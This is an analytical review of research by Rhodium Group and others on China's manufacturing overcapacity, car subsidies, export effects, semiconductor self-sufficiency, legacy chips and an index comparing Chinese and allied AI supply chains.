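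Local governments rely on manufacturers for tax revenue and jobs, so each has reason to keep its own plants open even when the country has too many. Rhodium's argument therefore doesn't depend on Beijing wanting idle factories. Some Chinese economists deny that Beijing favors overcapacity, and they have a point about the central government's intentions, since it ordered factory closures between 2016 and 2018 and promised in March 2024 to guard against overcapacity.

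A 2026 study for the European Parliament finds that the risks are sector-specific, while Rhodium Group calls the problem systemic. Rhodium's best evidence is that capacity utilization had fallen in every manufacturing sector surveyed except non-ferrous metals. But it found that BYD and SAIC, China's leading exporters of electric cars, were working close to full capacity. The two views are compatible if easy credit and weak demand affect most industries but harm foreign competitors only in some. The sector-by-sector view is more useful to a government deciding where to impose tariffs.

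### The case of cars

Subsidies meant to help car buyers can also keep too many carmakers in business. Rhodium Group's *China’s Subsidies Are Fueling “Involutionary” Competition in the Auto Sector* estimated that central government support for car purchases would reach a record RMB 342 billion in 2025. Of this, RMB 150 billion was for buyers who scrapped or traded in an old car, and RMB 192 billion was tax exemptions for electric and plug-in hybrid cars. The total equaled about 7% of the value of passenger car sales.

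The scrappage and trade-in payments were mostly fixed sums, which favored cheaper models. A payment of 20,000 yuan takes 20% off a car costing 100,000 yuan but under 7% off one costing 300,000. In the first half of 2025, the number of cars sold rose 11% while the value of sales rose only 0.8%, which implies a 10% fall in the average price. Price cuts on individual models were smaller than a year earlier, but buyers had moved toward cheaper cars.

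Falling incomes or cautious consumers could have caused the same shift, so Rhodium Group compared cars with home appliances and electronics. Subsidies for those products were a percentage of the price, up to a cap, and the products' average prices rose. The design of the car subsidy is therefore a plausible cause, but it isn't proven, because appliances also had to meet energy or water efficiency standards, which pushed buyers toward better models, and carmakers launched popular new cars at low prices during the same period.

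The subsidies also seem to have slowed the exit of weaker carmakers. Companies in the sector defaulted less often after mid-2024, and the largest firms' share of electric car sales fell. The industry's profit margin fell from 5.1% to 4.2% in a year. In China, price competition so intense that it destroys every firm's profits is called "involution". In June 2025 officials summoned carmakers to Beijing and told them to end their price wars, but the government kept subsidizing buyers in a way that rewarded low prices.

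But more than half of the RMB 342 billion is tax exemptions, which work like a percentage discount and do not favor cheap cars in the same way. Subsidies also only partly explain why Chinese cars sell abroad. Rhodium Group's *Why Are Chinese EVs So Cheap?* also credits China's dense network of suppliers.

### Effects on other countries

China's surplus in manufactured goods doubled from about $1 trillion in 2019 to about $2 trillion in 2025, or more than 6% of its GDP. The size of the surplus does not show how much of it is due to industrial policy. In *How China's Overcapacity Holds Back Emerging Economies*, Boullenois and Jordan (2024) found that weak imports explain China's imbalance better than strong exports do. Relative to the size of its economy, China's manufacturing exports in 2022 were not unusual, but its imports were lower than those of any other large economy. They linked this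 to weak household consumption. An undervalued currency probably contributes as well, since the International Monetary Fund estimated in February 2026 that the yuan was about 16% below its fair value. Rhodium's analysts treat low consumption and support for industry as parts of the same policy bias, but they do not estimate how much each contributes to the surplus. If low consumption contributes most, cutting subsidies would reduce the surplus less than raising household incomes would.

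The effects on poorer countries were mixed. Developing countries' share of world exports rose slightly between 2019 and 2022, from 19.8% to 20.4%, partly because their factories used Chinese components. Advanced economies' share fell by 2.7 percentage points. However, emerging economies became more dependent on China, which by 2022 supplied over half of their imports in 20% of product categories, up from 15% in 2019. Boullenois and Jordan calculated that China would have imported another $363 billion of goods in 2022 if its manufacturing imports had grown as much as its exports after 2019.

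Falling prices hide part of the growth in China's exports, because the country can ship many more goods without earning much more money. After adjusting for this, Rhodium Group found that China's share of world exports rose by 1.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 0.6 points before the adjustment. The 2026 report describes the adjusted pace as "nearly double" the unadjusted one in one place, but correctly says "more than double" elsewhere. The adjustment is imperfect, because average export prices also fall when a country sells more of its cheaper models.

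Rhodium projects that up to $650 billion of exports could be exposed to Chinese competition by 2030. For each product, it multiplied other countries' current exports by the market share China would gain by 2030 if its recent pace continued. For example, if other countries export $100 billion of a product and China's share has risen by two percentage points in two years, six more years at that pace would add another six points and put about $6 billion at risk.

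The method assumes that China's gains continue at the same speed, regardless of foreign tariffs or the yuan's exchange rate. It also leaves out growth in world demand, which could let a country export more even as its share shrinks. Rhodium Group argues the projection may be too low, because Chinese firms sometimes expand much faster once they catch up technologically. In image projectors, China's share of world exports rose from 10% to 30% in four years and then to 80% in two more.

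Rhodium Group describes the $650 billion as equivalent to 12% of the G7's manufacturing exports. The percentage indicates the scale of the exposure, not the share of exports the G7 would lose, because the accompanying chart includes losses for South Korea, Mexico and Taiwan, which are not in the G7. Rhodium says the EU's part, $224 billion, "would be lost", which is a stronger claim than its method can support.

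### Beijing's campaign against involution

Chinese leaders now accept part of Rhodium's diagnosis. Their campaign against involution includes closer scrutiny of predatory pricing, stricter environmental standards and pressure on large carmakers to pay suppliers on time. The government has also cut tax rebates on exports of solar equipment and batteries, which reduces an incentive to sell surplus goods abroad.

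As of May 2026, however, Rhodium Group found that the campaign did little to remove existing capacity. Between 2016 and 2018, Beijing gave provinces quotas for factory closures and judged local officials on whether they met them. The new campaign mostly lacks such targets and encourages firms to buy better equipment, which may leave the country with more capacity than before. A plan for petrochemicals issued in April 2026 treats plants over 20 years old as outdated, but only about 5% of China's polypropylene capacity and 6% of its polyethylene capacity is that old. Beijing also wanted the industry's value added to grow by more than 5% a year in 2025 and 2026.

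## China's push for self-sufficiency in chips and AI

The Chinese state has spent heavily on semiconductors, but they are still among the products for which China depends most on foreign companies. In *Thin Ice*, Goujon and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm TechInsights that Chinese chipmakers met about 12% of the country's demand in 2023. Including the output of foreign companies' plants in China raises the figure to 23%. Both are far below the 70% target associated with Made in China 2025.

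### The Big Fund and the AI fund

The government launched the Big Fund in 2014 with about RMB 139 billion and added a second phase of about RMB 204 billion in 2019. The third phase, launched in 2024, is worth RMB 344 billion ($47.5 billion), about as much as the first two combined. A separate fund for AI followed in January 2025, with initial capital of $8.2 billion.

Boullenois and colleagues treat the new funds as evidence that Beijing still relies on guidance funds to pay for industrial policy. The amounts also indicate that chips are a high priority. In Rhodium Group's list of the largest funds that central state-owned companies invested in during 2024 and 2025, the Big Fund's third phase was almost six times the size of the second largest, a fund for technology with military and civilian uses.

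These figures are what investors have committed, not what the funds have spent or achieved. In August 2026, Goujon and colleagues described the third phase, which had begun about two years earlier, as only "recently activated". The Big Fund is also just one source of money. *Thin Ice* puts total state subsidies for chipmaking at more than $150 billion over a decade, but that total is not enough to determine what Chinese firms would have built without help.

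### Memory, logic and chipmaking equipment

Results differ by type of chip. Boullenois and colleagues found that Chinese firms met about 10% to 15% of the country's demand for memory chips, which store data, in 2022. As with CT scanners, much of China's output came from foreign companies' factories. South Korean firms owned around 62% of memory production in China.

Chinese memory makers have since grown quickly. CXMT's share of world capacity for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, rose from 10% in 2024 to over 16% in 2026. YMTC had 13% of the world market for flash storage in early 2026. These global shares aren't directly comparable with the earlier figures for Chinese demand.

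CXMT's growth was partly luck. The AI boom led the three leading foreign makers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, to shift production toward high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips need. The resulting shortage of ordinary DRAM pushed up prices, and CXMT's revenue surged before it listed its shares in July 2026. China remains weak in high-bandwidth memory. The same three companies control the whole market, and US export controls ban sales to China. CXMT planned to begin mass production of it in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues considered its ability to do so unproven.

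The 2025 study found that foreign manufacturers of logic chips, which process data, kept their best manufacturing processes outside China. Chinese firms have had to develop advanced processes themselves. The industry labels process generations in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. By 2026 Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC had built some capacity at 7 nanometers, but Taiwan's TSMC alone had more than 11 times as much capacity in more advanced processes.

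Goujon and colleagues estimated how many Ascend AI chips Huawei could produce in 2027, depending on the share of chips that work and the share of 7-nanometer capacity that goes to AI chips instead of phones and other uses. Under the most pessimistic assumptions, China could make the logic parts for about 1.2 million Ascend chips. If half the chips worked and half the capacity went to AI, it could make enough for more than 6 million. Nvidia had already shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to September 2025.

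Even the higher estimate overstates China's position, because a logic part isn't a finished AI chip until it has high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's chips are also less efficient than Nvidia's, and its flagship system uses 2.5 times as much electricity to do the same computing. But Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for the equivalent of 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centers, even after adjusting for less efficient Chinese chips. They conclude that chip production, not power, limits China's computing capacity.

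Making more chips at home initially led China to buy more foreign equipment. Boullenois and colleagues found that imports of chipmaking equipment more than tripled between 2015 and 2023. Foreign suppliers still held about three quarters of the Chinese market in 2026, but Chinese suppliers were gaining share. Over the seven quarters after mid-2024, the top five foreign suppliers' sales in China fell by an average of 3% a year, while the top five Chinese suppliers' sales grew by 36% a year. Foreign sales had risen sharply just before this period, so some of the decline may be a return to normal. By late 2025, the Chinese firm Naura had overtaken Japan's Tokyo Electron and America's KLA to become the third-largest supplier in China of equipment other than lithography machines.

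According to Rhodium's data, companies from the US and its partners supply the entire world market for lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Chinese plants depend on these companies for maintenance as well as new machines. In August 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing export-controlled equipment already installed in China. That could reduce China's existing chip output as well as slow its growth.

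### The dispute over legacy chips

Legacy chips, made with processes of 28 nanometers and above, make up nearly 90% of chips sold worldwide. They manage power, read sensors and control motors in products from cars to medical devices. Making them doesn't require the most advanced lithography machines, so Chinese firms could keep expanding in this market after the US restricted advanced chips in 2022.

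Goujon and colleagues measured this expansion with a database of chip plants from SEMI, an industry association. They counted how many wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, each plant could start per month. To compare plants that use different wafer sizes, they converted all capacity to 200-millimeter wafers. A 300-millimeter wafer counts as 2.25 of these because it has 2.25 times the area. "Planned" capacity included every investment announced by December 2023. They excluded memory chips. They assigned each plant to the country where it is located, so a foreign company's plant in China counts as Chinese capacity.

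On this basis, China planned to add about 4 million wafers a month and the rest of the world 3.3 million, which gave China 55% of the planned expansion. Companies sometimes cancel plants they have announced, so these figures could have been too high. The database is also imprecise about processes and may list a plant with both 20- and 45-nanometer lines under only the 20-nanometer process.

China's expansion in legacy chips has been faster than expected. *Thin Ice* put China's share of world production at 31% in 2023 and cited a projection by TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, of 39% of capacity by 2027. According to Rhodium's 2026 report, China reached 40% of production in 2025 and will have about half of capacity by 2030. Both reports treat production and capacity as interchangeable, but China's share of production would be lower than its share of capacity if its plants stood idle more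 often than those elsewhere.

*Thin Ice* sets out four "theories of harm", or reasons why this growth might hurt other countries.

Subsidized Chinese plants could drive out foreign producers by selling large volumes of chips below cost. Goujon and colleagues looked for signs of this in capacity utilization and found the data inconclusive, since rates at three Chinese chipmakers were moving toward the global average. They also compared investment with sales. Chinese contract chipmakers invested far more relative to their sales than foreign rivals did between 2015 and 2022, but any young industry that builds plants before it has customers would do the same. Prices would be better evidence, but buyers negotiate them privately. According to Chinese industry reports, Chinese firms won customers from Samsung and others with lower prices, and foreign competitors responded by cutting their own prices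 by 10% to 30%.

Flooding is also more likely for power and analog chips, which are fairly easy to replace with another supplier's. Microcontrollers, the small processors that run devices such as car parts, are harder to replace because they use proprietary software. *Thin Ice* reports that China was expanding fastest at 20 to 40 nanometers, a range it says is popular for microcontrollers. Much of the new capacity may therefore be for chips that, by the study's reasoning, are less likely to flood the market.

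Chinese chips could replace foreign ones in China and later abroad. The evidence for this is better. China's chip imports fell 15.4% by value in 2023, and although weak demand explains some of the decline, Chinese firms had been gaining market share at home for years. Their share of China's power chip market rose from around 6% in 2015 to 23% in 2021, and their share of its analog chip market rose from around 6% in 2016 to 14% in 2022.

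In a crisis, Beijing could use legacy chips as coercive leverage by threatening to cut off countries that need them. Goujon and colleagues rely on an analogy with gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. After China restricted exports of both in August 2023, shipments to most countries began to recover, but those to the US and the Netherlands remained at zero and those to Japan stayed low. All three countries lead the controls on chip technology for China. This is good evidence that Beijing is willing to use such leverage, but not that legacy chips would provide as much of it, because chips have more alternative suppliers than these metals do.

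**Cybersecurity.** Chinese manufacturers could tamper with chips to enable spying or sabotage. The main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that hacked American infrastructure, but it got in through means such as stolen passwords, not altered chips. Goujon and colleagues also acknowledge that non-Chinese components can be vulnerable. This theory therefore has the least direct evidence, but they expected policymakers to find it convenient because security restrictions don't require proof of dumping or economic injury.

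Tariffs are harder to design because most Chinese chips enter the US inside finished goods. The US already charged a 25% tariff on these chips in 2024, but a tariff on the chip alone has little effect.

Analysts at CSIS and at Ifri, a French research institute, have argued that the feared chip glut is overstated or that China will absorb most of the new output itself. China's low self-sufficiency supports this view, since Chinese firms can expand considerably just by replacing imports. Goujon and colleagues accept that fears of a glut may be "overblown" if domestic demand grows as Chinese chipmakers expect. But this argument does little to address the fear of import substitution, because foreign suppliers still lose sales when Chinese chips replace imports, even if world markets are not flooded.

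Events since 2024 have not settled the argument. China's capacity grew faster than projected, but Rhodium's 2026 report gives no price data for legacy chips and still treats falling prices outside China as a future danger. The recent rise in memory prices is little evidence either way, because *Thin Ice* did not count memory chips.

### AI as industrial policy

AI was not one of MIC25's ten sectors, but it has become central to later policies. Rhodium Group counted 52 mentions of it in the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, up from six in the previous plan and four in the one before. The number of local policies with AI in the title rose from two in 2016 to 584 in 2025. These counts measure political attention, not spending. Rhodium argues that Beijing now treats AI less as a separate industry than as infrastructure for upgrading all the others.

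The main program is "AI+", which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though Goujon and colleagues note that these targets are vague and hard to measure. A plan for manufacturing followed in January 2026, with targets of three to five general-purpose models for industry, 1,000 industrial AI agents and 500 uses for AI.

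The state also tries to create demand by buying AI. In the first half of 2024, government bodies and state-owned companies offered contracts worth over RMB 1.3 billion for large AI models, more than twice the total for all of 2023. That is still under $200 million, too little to support an industry. New rules from January 2026 give Chinese products, including software, preference in public purchasing, which could matter more as the market grows.

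Rhodium Group argues that the main obstacle is customers' unwillingness to pay. Chinese consumers and companies, even state-owned ones, are reluctant to spend on software, and Chinese AI developers have undercut foreign rivals by as much as 90% to 97%. Services, where AI earns money fastest, also make up just over half of China's economy, compared with about three quarters in advanced economies. However, the price war could also result from too many developers chasing market share. Chinese carmakers have fought a price war too, even though their customers were used to paying for cars.

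Rhodium cites a ranking of the world's top 100 AI applications by annual recurring revenue (income from subscriptions and similar contracts) that includes only four Chinese companies. They earned $447 million, or 1.23% of the group's $36.4 billion. But Rhodium also cites a ranking of the 100 largest AI products, again by recurring revenue, that includes 23 Chinese developers, 19 of which earned most of their revenue abroad. The two rankings must define their subjects differently, so the 1.23% figure is less reliable than it looks.

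Subscription revenue also excludes AI that companies sell inside other products. More than 20 Chinese carmakers have announced plans to put large models into their vehicles, and all the major Chinese phone brands have added them to their phones. Rhodium Group suggests that China may earn more from AI this way than from software. If so, the revenue will appear in car and phone sales, and a ranking of AI applications will understate China's AI revenue.

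### An index of the AI "stack"

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon and colleagues argue that Washington pays too much attention to chips, cloud computing and models, where the US is strong. They compare China with a bloc they call the "G7+" (the G7, the rest of the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel). Their index has eight layers, which form the "stack" that AI needs.

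The index converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4, so a 50% share scores 2. The researchers usually measure shares by where production takes place. They score individual products, average those scores by group, and average the group scores to get a score for the layer. In semiconductors, for example, the G7+ scores 3.5 for equipment, 3.7 for materials, 2.0 for legacy chips, 3.6 for the most advanced chips and 3.1 for memory, which average 3.2.

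The table gives the G7+ score first and China's second. The last two columns show two imagined outcomes for 2035.

| Layer | 2026 | "Winning" | "Game Over" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.3 / 3.0 | 1.3 / 2.5 | 0.3 / 3.0 |
| Energy | 1.3 / 1.6 | 1.8 / 1.6 | 0.8 / 2.6 |
| Semiconductors | 3.2 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 0.6 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 / 0.9 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 2.6 / 1.4 |
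| AI models | 2.7 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 2.7 / 3.1 |
| Connectivity | 2.3 / 1.7 | 2.6 / 1.4 | 1.7 / 2.3 |
| Connected devices | 1.2 / 2.6 | 1.7 / 1.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 |
| Applications and services | 3.1 / 0.8 | 3.5 / 0.5 | 2.6 / 1.3 |

Goujon and colleagues call the G7+ dominant in chips and cloud infrastructure. The chip score depends heavily on America's partners, as the US alone scores only 0.7, barely above China. The US leads in cloud infrastructure even without its partners. American companies spent about ten times as much on data centers as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. China dominates connected devices, especially drones, although the G7+ still leads in industrial robots.

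The index uses simple averages, which can hide bottlenecks. A country needs both wafer-cleaning and lithography machines to make chips, but the index gives them the same weight even though lithography machines are much harder to replace. China's score of 0.6 for semiconductors also combines a strong position in legacy chips with a very weak one in equipment. Treating the bloc as a single unit is another simplification, since its members don't act together. Goujon and colleagues write that harmonious policymaking among them is "not today's reality".

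The tie in AI models is the most debatable result. The score combines tests of ability with each side's share of downloads from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models had 41% of those downloads in 2025 and American models 31%. But the download share leaves out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, which are the main American products. If the two indicators count equally, as the method implies, China must have scored roughly 3.8 out of 4 for ability. That is generous, because Goujon and colleagues also report that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to 14 months since 2023.

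Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in a chart published in August 2026, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The ranking came from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Chinese developers are close to the frontier, but the tie in Rhodium's index doesn't hold for the most capable models.

A competitive model does not make China self-sufficient, because Chinese developers rent computing power abroad and some have used smuggled chips. They also use distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often American. Goujon and colleagues say it is hard to know how much of China's progress depends on these methods. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has reportedly blamed a shortage of computing power for China's gap with the US. According to Boullenois and colleagues, MERICS, a Berlin research institute, found in 2019 that China had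 substantially reduced its dependence on imports in AI but still struggled with semiconductors.

The scenarios for 2035 show what might widen or narrow these gaps. In "Winning", the G7+ countries coordinate their trade and security rules, shut Chinese suppliers out of sensitive networks and build their own supply chains. Chinese makers of legacy chips lose export markets, so Chinese equipment companies have fewer customers. In "Game Over", these countries quarrel and loosen their export controls. China then makes 55% of the world's legacy chips and holds 25% of capacity at 7 nanometers and below, up from 7% today.

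Goujon and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions. Many of the numbers, including the 25%, are their own assumptions, so the scores illustrate their argument for a coalition but don't test it. The report is inconsistent about the most important chip technology, the most advanced kind of lithography. According to the main text, China makes a breakthrough in it by 2035 in "Game Over", but the appendix assumes that China still lacks it.
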